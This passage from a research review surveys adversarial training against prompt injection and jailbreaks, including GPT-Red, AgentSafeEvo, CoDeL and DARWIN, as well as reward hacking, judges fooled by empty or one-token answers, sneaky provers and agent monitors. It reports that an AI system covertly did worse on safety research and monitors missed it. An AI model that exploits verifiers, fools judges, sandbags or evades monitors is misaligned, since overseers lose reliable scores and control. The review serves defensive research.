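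GPT-5.6 did worse against some recorded attacks than against a live attacker, partly because the live test includes all of GPT-Red's failed attempts, while one of the recorded sets consists of attacks chosen because they had often worked. Grading errors also keep some scores below 100%.

The 3.77% figure is also counted per attempt, so it may understate the risk from an attacker who can try many times. It isn't comparable with the 84% of scenarios in which GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1.

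### Has anyone trained a new attacker against GPT-5.6?

In these injection tests, the only attacker that adapted to GPT-5.6 was GPT-Red, and GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red could search for new wording during the test, but it didn't learn from GPT-5.6 as it had from earlier models. The hardened Go program also beat every adversary it had trained on, but it lost most of its games to a new one.

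Neither the paper nor OpenAI's post reports training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6. The most natural experiment would be to resume GPT-Red's training with GPT-5.6 as the target. Training a second attacker from a different model, without access to GPT-Red's attacks, would be a more independent test.

The security vendor Penligent writes that, according to the system card, four private red-team organisations tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month from 3 June 2026, and that OpenAI dealt with their findings before launch. This testing is useful, but it gives no success rate for attacks on the repaired model. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. That search covered harmful requests from users, not prompt injections.

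OpenAI's jailbreak results suggest that the gains are specific to injections. In a test where attackers could probe the model and change tactics over a conversation, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI treats the result as provisional because the test is still changing. GPT-Red also had less training on jailbreaks, so its attacks may have given GPT-5.6 little practice resisting them.

### Freezing the attacker in smaller experiments

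Smaller teams have published the comparison that is missing for GPT-5.6, training the same defender with and without a learning attacker.

*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One copy, the attacker, writes complete tasks for an agent, including the user's request, the tools and their outputs. The other, the defender, tries to carry them out safely. In the control, the attacker still writes new tasks throughout training, but its way of writing them doesn't change. This is a stronger control than a fixed list of attacks, because the defender keeps seeing new examples.

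In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter defender called CoDeL against a search program. The program records which kinds of injection have worked, concentrates on the most promising, and prompts a language model to write new injections. The language model isn't trained, so the attacker learns only through its record.

A third comparison uses DARWIN-Guard, a filter that screens requests for harm before they reach a model. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained the filter against an attacker that keeps adding to a library of jailbreak strategies.

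The table gives attack success rates, except for DARWIN-Guard, where it gives the share of harmful prompts missed, averaged over nine benchmarks. The researchers tested AgentSafeEvo's learning attacker with and without an extra weighting step, and the table shows results for the version without it.

| Defender and test | Before this training | Frozen attacker or fixed attacks | Learning attacker |
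|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSafeEvo, Agent-SafetyBench | 49.1% | 31.0% | 22.9% |
| AgentSafeEvo, MCP Security Bench | 60.4% | 38.6% | 32.9% |
| CoDeL, AgentDojo | 36.4% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Self-RedTeam, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| DARWIN-Guard, nine benchmarks | 15.3% | 10.4% | 5.0% |

Training against the learning attacker produced the better defender in every row, but training against fixed attacks or a frozen attacker alone produced about half to four-fifths of the total improvement. The learning attacker made almost no difference on AgentDojo, which is not included in the AgentSafeEvo rows. The attack success rate there was 6.7% after training with the frozen attacker and 6.2% after the full method.

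Liu and colleagues report that self-play in Self-RedTeam improved safety by 17.33% over training on fixed attacks. This figure appears to be the average relative change across 11 benchmarks for one model, Qwen2.5-14B. More than half of it comes from one benchmark where attack success fell from 0.3% to zero, which counts as a 100% improvement. Without that benchmark, the average is about 9%. The fall in attack success from 50.5% to 37.2% on WildJailbreak is better evidence, although the training requests came from the same collection.

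CoDeL shows why fixed attacks stop being useful. When Yang and colleagues trained it on AgentDojo's original attacks, the attacks' success rate during training fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds and eventually reached zero, so the defender had little to learn from the later rounds. Yet that defender still failed in 9.7% of the test cases. When it was trained against the evolving attacker, the attacks' success rate fell more slowly and less evenly, from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds, and the defender did better in the test.

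Qi and colleagues separated the effect of fresh examples from the effect of an attacker that adapts, giving each version the same budget and number of examples. Their filter missed 10.4% of harmful prompts after training on a fixed collection written by the strongest attacker. It missed 7.5% when the same attacker was frozen but wrote new attacks during training. With the full method, in which the attacker's library also grew in response to the filter, it missed 5.0%. So roughly half the gain over a fixed collection came from fresh examples, and the rest came from the attacker adapting.

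All these tests used benchmarks with fixed attacks. They show that practice against a learning opponent helps a defender handle unfamiliar scripted attacks, but they don't measure how much the defender's performance drops against an adaptive attacker.

Attacks can get past defenses much more often just because their scripts are unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand so that the harmful action looked like a normal part of the task and came later. The new attacks had the same goals and injection points as the originals and were no more adaptive. Attack success rose from 8.3% to 54.2% against the TSGuard filter and from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta-SecAlign.

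### Attacks that win without teaching anything

A learning attacker can also become too strong to be a good training partner. In AgentSafeEvo, the defender tries each task several times. It earns 1 for staying safe and 1 for doing the legitimate work, and loses 1 for each failure, so its reward runs from −2 to 2. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average:

R_A = −(1/K) × (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_K),

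where *K* is the number of tries and R_1 to R_K are the defender's rewards.

As in Trident's training, the defender learns from how each of its tries compares with the others. If four tries earn 2, 2, −2 and −2, training makes the first two responses more likely and the others less likely. If all four earn −2, no response is better than the others, so the defender learns nothing. The attacker earns 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, so its reward favors tasks that the defender fails on every try and therefore can't learn from.

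Wang and colleagues therefore gave more weight to tasks on which the defender's results varied. Applying this weighting to both the attacker's and the defender's updates lowered attack success on Agent-SafetyBench from 22.9% to 17.8%. It also raised the agent's accuracy in ALFWorld, a test of planning in simulated households, from 36.7% to 43.7%. Weighting only the attacker's updates reduced attack success further, to 14.1%, but ALFWorld accuracy fell to 29.1%, so a developer who looked only at attack success would have chosen the less capable agent.

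### Beyond the training partner

Self-RedTeam includes a theorem that seems to guarantee general robustness. A judge scores every exchange between −1 and 1, and the defender tries to raise the score while the attacker tries to lower it. A plain refusal scores 0. The defender can average 0 by always refusing, so its average can't be negative at equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its policy. If some prompt produced a negative score, the attacker could do better by sending only that prompt, so the two sides wouldn't be at equilibrium. At equilibrium, every response must therefore score at least 0, which the theorem counts as safe.

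The argument is sound, but it applies only if training meets its conditions. The attacker must be able to send any prompt, but a real attacking model sends only those it has learned to write. If the attacker never writes a certain kind of attack, the defender's reward doesn't depend on how the defender would respond to it, just as an inspector learns nothing about protecting site B from an attacker who never goes there. "Safe" also means safe according to the judge. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

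AgentSafeEvo trained an attacker and a defender together, and the final attacker still beat the final defender in 49.82% of cases. The same attacker beat the original defender in 92.59% of cases, so training the defender cut this attacker's success rate by about 43 points. Comparing only the first and last pairs would show a drop of only about 6 points, from 55.81%, because the attacker also became much stronger during training.

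Much of that attacker's improvement carried over to other defenders. Training raised its success by 37 points both against the original version of its partner and against Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model it hadn't trained against. Its success against GPT-5 rose from 12.3% to 22.5%. An attacker's progress during self-play therefore need not depend on quirks of the defender it trains with.

Tests with other teams' attackers better measure general robustness. Yang and colleagues ran two suites, AutoDojo and ASPI, that adapt their injections to the defence being tested. Attacks on CoDeL succeeded 8.1% of the time on AutoDojo and 12.4% on ASPI, compared with 4.2% on the ordinary benchmark. For Meta-SecAlign, the next best defence, the rates were 18.9% on AutoDojo and 17.5% on ASPI. CoDeL's results are good for such a small model. But Yang and colleagues didn't run the version of CoDeL trained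 on fixed attacks through the same suites, so it isn't known how much training against a learning attacker contributed.

Self-RedTeam helped less against an outside attacker that plans over several turns of conversation. With Qwen2.5-14B, it reduced the success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly refines a single prompt, from 21.8% to 10.8%, but reduced that of X-Teaming, the multi-turn attacker, only from 76% to 66%. Both comparisons are with the original model, so they too don't show whether Self-RedTeam works better than training on fixed attacks.

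The most discouraging result comes from Qi and colleagues, who tested DARWIN's attacker on four released defenders that had not encountered it before. The defenders came from two earlier projects, MAGIC and Lifelong Safety Alignment, which had also trained attackers and defenders against each other. DARWIN's attacker could combine up to three strategies from its library of 200, reacted to each failure, and had up to 60 queries per request.

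| Released defender | Attack success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 2.8 |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 6.3 |
| MAGIC, Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 12.5 |
| Lifelong Safety Alignment | 92% | 20.6 |

These defenders clearly hadn't become robust to jailbreaks in general, but training with a learning attacker may still have helped them. The same attacker also succeeded in 93.7% of cases against GPT-5.5 and 78.2% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it is a hard opponent for almost any model. Qi and colleagues give no results for the four models before their adversarial training, so it is unclear whether the training improved them.

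The attacker's strategies were also selected on a close relative of the two MAGIC defenders that failed every time. To enter the library, a strategy had to succeed at least 80% of the time against that model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A fairer test of adaptation would select the strategies on an unrelated model and compare the results.

### Forgetting and refusing too much

A defender that concentrates on the newest attacks could forget the old ones, as the inspector did when moving back and forth between sites. The larger experiments show little sign of this. In AgentSafeEvo, later defenders did better against the attackers from every stage, and DARWIN's later filters kept their resistance to earlier attackers. The same was true of attackers in GPT-Red's smaller self-play run, where later ones were almost always better against both old and new defenders. A defender has to remember old attacks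 to be robust, but remembering them isn't enough, as the nine-round Go defender showed.

Models more often lost ordinary abilities. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B by self-play alone, its score on a test of conversational quality fell from 36.9 to 21.0. Mixing in ordinary examples written by the original model brought the score back up to 38.1 but raised attack success on WildJailbreak from 27.2% to 37.2%, so part of the apparent safety had come from giving less useful answers.

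A model could defeat every jailbreak by refusing every request, so the training has to penalize unnecessary refusals. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker can also win by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request. Without such a penalty, a model can end up refusing almost everything. Liu and colleagues tested another method, LLM-LAT, which almost eliminated harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B but cut its rate of compliance with harmless requests from 92.4% to 0.4%.

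DARWIN-Guard learns from harmless requests that its attacker has disguised to look suspicious. On a benchmark of harmless requests about sensitive subjects, it let 80% through. It let through 59% when trained without the disguised examples, and only 25% when trained without any harmless examples. These two stricter versions caught more harmful prompts, so they would have scored higher on a test that contained only those.

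OpenAI says the extra training did not affect GPT-5.6's general abilities or make it refuse legitimate requests by default, but gives no figures.

### What it costs

Training against a learning attacker doesn't always take much longer. In Self-RedTeam, self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks, mostly because the model had to write the attacks during training. When Liu and colleagues added ordinary examples to both methods, they took almost the same total time, about three and a half hours for Llama 3.1 8B.

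GPT-Red required far more computing power. OpenAI used about as much to train the attacker as it uses to teach a whole model new skills. One trained attacker can supply attacks for several later models, which spreads that computation across them. However, the defence may weaken if OpenAI keeps using the same attacker after its models have learned to resist it. Repeating the attacker's training for each new model would keep the attacks hard to resist, but few other developers could afford to do this.

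An attacker may need a much smaller budget than that. DARWIN's attacker beat the four released defenders without training a language model. It rewrote its prompts with a freely available 7-billion-parameter model. It chose its strategies using its library and a record, kept from one request to the next, of which sequences had worked against the same defender.

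## Verifiers that score a model while it learns from the scores

OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for beating other models, but a language model can also become an adaptive opponent without being told to attack anything. Developers often train a model by having a second program, the verifier, score its answers. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the model writes a wrong answer that scores well, training reinforces that answer too, so the model gradually learns to exploit the verifier's mistakes. This is called *reward hacking*, and it requires no intent to deceive.

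For open-ended answers, the verifier is usually a *reward model*, a language model that has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a score R, and the standard formula for the probability that people prefer answer 0 to answer 1 is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(R_1 − R_0)).

A two-point lead, for example, means an 88% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The developer then freezes the reward model and trains another model, the learner, to score highly. The learner's answers change during training and may end up unlike any in the fixed set of recorded answers the reward model was trained on.

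### True quality rises and then falls

Measuring the damage requires knowing how good the answers really are, and human judgements are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, optimised a language model against each one, and tracked both the smaller model's score and the gold score.

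They measured how far the learner had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gold score after reinforcement learning closely follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The gold score starts at 0, rises faster with a larger α, and stops improving sooner with a larger β. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, in which an unchanging learner writes n answers and the reward model picks one. For this method, the formula for the gold score is R(d) = d(α − βd). They chose it using data for n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully for n up to 60,000.

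Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4. These values are invented, but they give the typical shape for reinforcement learning:

| Distance d | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 8 | 12.2 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0 | −1.7 |

The gold score peaks where log d = α/β − 1, at a distance of about 4.5, and falls back to its starting value by 12.2. The score from the small reward model keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would have no reason to stop training.

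Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes of the growing gap between the scores. The first is noise: if a score is true quality plus random error, choosing the answers with the highest scores partly selects for lucky errors. When the error has a third of the variance of true quality, a 4-point rise in the score brings only about a 3-point rise in quality. This noise makes the score overstate quality but can't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the second cause, answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

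Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the problem. A learner with 6 billion parameters exploited the reward model about as much as one with 1.2 billion, although these were the only two sizes tested. Gao and colleagues caution that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the formulas may fail for models that can.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the learner directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

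### Accurate on fixed answers, fooled in training

For maths problems with known answers, a rule-based verifier can use hand-written rules to compare the learner's final answer with the correct one. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that these verifiers almost never accept a wrong answer but reject about 14% of right ones, for example because the learner wrote 45° instead of π/4. The verifiers rejected more right answers from stronger models.

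Huang and colleagues therefore added a small language model to recheck answers the rules had rejected. A 7-billion-parameter learner averaged 57.3% on six maths benchmarks with an off-the-shelf model in this role, compared with 55.0% using rules alone.

They then fine-tuned the second checker, and it improved on a fixed set of answers. It accepted 62% of the right answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were right. But after about 450 steps of reinforcement learning, the checker's scores shot up, while those from GPT-4o, the reference judge, later fell steeply. The learner had learned to get high scores from the checker by answering with a single symbol or a long stretch of gibberish. Even at its best, the learner averaged only 55.6%. In a similar experiment on general science, the learner scored 35.9% on a benchmark of graduate-level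 questions, slightly below its 36.4% before training.

The table compares four second checkers. The first results column shows how many correct answers each checker accepted after the rules had rejected them. The next two columns show how often scripted attacks fooled each checker.

| Second checker | Right answers accepted | Fooled by empty symbols | Fooled by misleading openings | Exploited in training? |
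|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf model | 49% | 23.6% | 21.7% | No |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 62% | 29.5% | 35.0% | Yes |
| General-verifier | 86% | 5.9% | 22.1% | No |
| xVerify-3B | 78% | 0.2% | 0.2% | No |

Accuracy on fixed answers doesn't predict which checker a learner will exploit. The scripted attacks don't fully predict this either, since they often fooled the off-the-shelf model, which the learner never exploited. Huang and colleagues suspect that their learner was too weak to find the flaw. A stronger learner might also find a flaw in xVerify, the only one of the four checkers that did well on both tests. xVerify gives its verdict directly, whereas the others first write out their reasoning, which misleading text in the answer can influence. During training, xVerify's scores stayed within 0.004 of the reference judge's.

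The reference judge, GPT-4o, was itself a language model. It agreed closely with people on ordinary answers, but that agreement was also measured on a fixed test. The learners' benchmark results moved in the same direction as GPT-4o's scores, so the conclusions about the fine-tuned checker and xVerify don't depend on GPT-4o alone.

### Judges that accept an empty answer

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) began with a training run that had collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, scored a much smaller 7-billion-parameter learner by comparing each response with a reference answer. By the end, 94% of the learner's responses were the same two-word heading with nothing after it. The judge marked about 90% of the learner's responses correct.

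The researchers then tested a range of judges with ten empty responses, either punctuation or stock opening phrases, across five sets of questions. The table shows how often each judge accepted them, on average and for the worst combination of response and question set.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
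| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a verifier | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Zhao and colleagues trained Master-RM-7B, the retrained judge, on 160,000 ordinary examples from an earlier project, plus 20,000 first sentences of solutions, all labelled as wrong. The verifier in the row above it started from the same model but trained on only the 160,000 examples. Most of the improvement over plain Qwen2.5-7B therefore came from ordinary training as a verifier. The added sentences mainly helped in the worst case.

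None of the ten test responses was in the added training data, so the judge did more than memorise a list. But the test responses were fixed and resembled the training examples. Zhao and colleagues also found six new phrases by searching for text similar to the known ones, but report results for them only on GPT-4o. They had discovered the problem while using a judge to train a learner, but they don't report doing this with Master-RM. Their results show that Master-RM resists new scripted responses similar to those it was trained on. The fine-tuned checker in the maths experiments suggests that good results on fixed answers may not last once a learner is trained on the checker's scores.

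A judge's prompt can greatly affect its error rate. Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 0.4% of the empty symbols in Huang and colleagues' test, probably because their prompt for untrained judges left out the question and warned about nonsense answers. When Zhao and colleagues left out the question, the same judge's average error rate fell from 87.6% to zero on primary-school maths, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning. They suspect that large judges sometimes solve the problem themselves and compare their own answer, instead of the learner's, with the reference.

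### Training a verifier against a sneaky prover

In a *prover-verifier game*, one model (the prover) writes solutions and a usually smaller one (the verifier) judges them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained both on primary-school maths problems with known answers. Each round works as follows:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its training examples come from the original prover and, after the first round, from the provers of earlier rounds too.
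2. The researchers freeze the verifier and return the prover to its starting point.
3. For each problem, the program tells the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier, and a sneaky one should write an incorrect solution that does.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the prover in both roles. A solution that scores below the average for its batch earns −1. One above the average earns its margin if it suits the role, and loses that margin if it doesn't.
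5. The prover's new solutions go into the training data, and a new verifier starts from scratch.

The prover starts over each time, so every finished verifier faces a newly trained attacker. In the nine-round Go experiment, the adversaries instead continued from one round to the next. Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate provers that were only sneaky, using three reward rules, one of which rewarded persuasion alone.

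These attackers generally needed more training to find a weakness as the rounds went on. When the verifier's original training used a hundredth of the computing power of the prover's, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it used a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept working until a late round. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because a prover similar to the verifier can more easily anticipate its mistakes. These results are encouraging, but 8,000 steps is a limited amount of training, and some of the Go adversaries succeeded only after a long period without progress.

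Kirchner and colleagues also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover trained only to get right answers, its solutions became harder for people to check. In the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged them about as well as the original prover's solutions, although the new prover solved many more problems. However, people became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions. This result comes from a pilot with design flaws, but it fits the finding that the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler.

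The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness. To avoid this loss of accuracy, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses one model to solve the problem and another, the translator, to turn the solution into a proof the verifier can check. The sneaky translator receives the correct answer, so it can concentrate on arguing for a wrong one.

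A simpler test is to instruct a prover to deceive without training it to. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued for wrong answers to difficult science questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, judged its arguments. Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers. When Sonnet was also instructed to keep up a convincing defence and knew that the verifier was a smaller model, Haiku accepted 9.1%, though the difference could easily be due to chance. According to the paper, these rates cover two particular strategies, so they don't estimate the risk from every adaptive prover.

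### Updating the verifier

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of replacing the reward model periodically during training. If k reward models each guide an equal part of the total distance d, the final gold score rises by

β × d × log k.

In the example above, a learner that travels a distance of 12.2 against one reward model gets a gold score of 0. If it traveled the same total distance against four reward models in succession, its gold score would be about 6.8. This assumes that each new reward model gives as much benefit as the first and that the distances add up.

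Later results were less favourable. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models, collecting new comparisons of the latest learner's answers in each round. The reward models became more robust, but for most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method. Keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the learner from its original version was also safer, because learners that continued from the previous round often couldn't unlearn early mistakes.

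Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead trained an attacker to find the reward model's mistakes in advance. The attacker uses a second reward model as a rough check on quality. If R_1 is the target's score and R_2 is the second model's, the attacker earns

R_1 − λR_2

for any answer that the target scores above the average ordinary answer, where λ is usually greater than 1. It therefore looks for answers that only the target likes. Each round adds about 1,000 of these to the training data, labelled as worse than an ordinary answer, and trains a new reward model from scratch.

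The dedicated attacker was far more effective than a learner that exploited the reward model by accident. In a test with a gold model, every attack produced an answer that the target scored above average and the gold model scored very low. A learner trained three times as long as was best for its real performance produced such answers on only 1.3% of prompts. The attacker had some help, since it could submit the most promising of four answers per prompt.

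After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer worked, but the reward model might have learned to resist only that one method. Bukharin and colleagues also used the retrained reward models to train new learners, which could train for three times as many steps as usual without reward hacking. This is good evidence that the protection extends beyond the original attacker, though a longer run or a stronger learner might still find a weakness.

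Other methods update the verifier while the learner is still training. *Cooper* (2025) reports that this counters reward hacking and works better than either fixed rules or a fixed reward model alone. This result supports continuous updating, but it doesn't show how well the final verifier would hold up against a new adversary.

Training a model and its verifier together can also cause a failure that no outside attacker would. *V1* (2026), which uses one model as both solver and verifier, warns that the solver may start writing empty or obviously wrong solutions. The verifier earns a high reward for identifying these easy cases as wrong, so its score improves while the solver gets worse. In self-play, too, success against the current partner can hide a decline.

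*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends scoring a trained model twice, once with the verifier used in training and once with a panel of verifiers the model has never encountered. A model that has only learned to satisfy the training verifier should fail the second test. The panel should include verifiers of different designs, since similar ones may share a weakness.

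### Checking the work or judging its appearance

A verifier that checks every step of a formal proof gives the learner much less to exploit than one that judges whether a proof looks convincing. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that optimising a model against a learned verifier amounts to an adversarial attack on the verifier, and contrasts such a verifier with a deterministic compiler.

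*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) provides the most direct comparison. The model in the study explains decisions made by rules written as computer code, so a program can determine exactly which explanations are right. The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter model against this exact checker and against versions of it with one part deliberately broken. They also used the exact checker to score every answer in all the runs. Training against one overly lenient checker produced lower true scores than training against the exact one in every repeat of the experiment, and the difference was statistically significant in most repeats. A second lenient checker lowered true scores even more. Since the model and the task stayed the same, the difference can be attributed to the checker.

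A verifier can check answers exactly and still check for the wrong thing. If the task is to infer a general rule from labelled examples but the verifier tests only those examples, a learner can pass by memorising the labels. Even a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement as written, which may not be the one intended.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses how a learner's reward can rise while its correctness falls. Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. If 60% of the learner's answers are right and 5% are wrong but accepted, the average reward is 0.65. If training changes those shares to 40% and 40%, the reward rises to 0.80, though the learner gets a third fewer answers right.

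Whether training increases such errors may depend on how many prompts the same wrong answer works on. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one view that reinforcement learning copes well with verifier errors and any hacking comes from the original model, and a competing view that training amplifies hacking. In the paper's own experiments, hacking increased as shortcuts worked on more prompts, but the effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. A judge that accepts the same empty answer on almost any question is therefore more dangerous than one that makes as many unrelated errors.

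Exact checking also has a drawback, because rules that are too narrow reject right answers. In the science experiment, Huang and colleagues' rule-based verifier accepted only 47% of right answers. Their learner scored 41.4% with that verifier alone and 45.0% with General-verifier added. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong language-model verifier matters most when answers are difficult to check by rule. A sensible compromise is to use exact checks wherever they work and a learned verifier only for the rest, although the learner can still exploit the learned verifier in those cases.

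### What carries over to monitors of AI agents

Like a reward model, a monitor scores a record of an AI agent's behaviour. If the developer trains the agent to avoid the monitor's alarms, the agent may learn to behave well, or it may learn misbehaviour that the monitor doesn't recognise. The evidence on reward models applies fairly directly to this kind of training.

If the monitor only raises alarms and its scores never affect training, the agent has no direct incentive to exploit its mistakes. Some indirect pressure may remain, for example if the reward comes from another model with the same blind spots, or if developers keep adjusting the agent until the alarms stop. The experiments on reward models don't measure either effect, so their numbers can't predict how often such a monitor will fail.

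The difference between checking a fact exactly and judging how work looks still matters. A program can confirm that an agent sent a file to a forbidden address, but it is much harder to tell whether an agent did its best on an open-ended research task, because there is usually no reference result.

A monitor can also fail just because the behaviour is new. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures by a long-running model that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused internal access, used the failures to build new evaluations, and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitors had mostly missed unscripted behaviour in which GPT-6 Astra covertly did worse work on some safety research.
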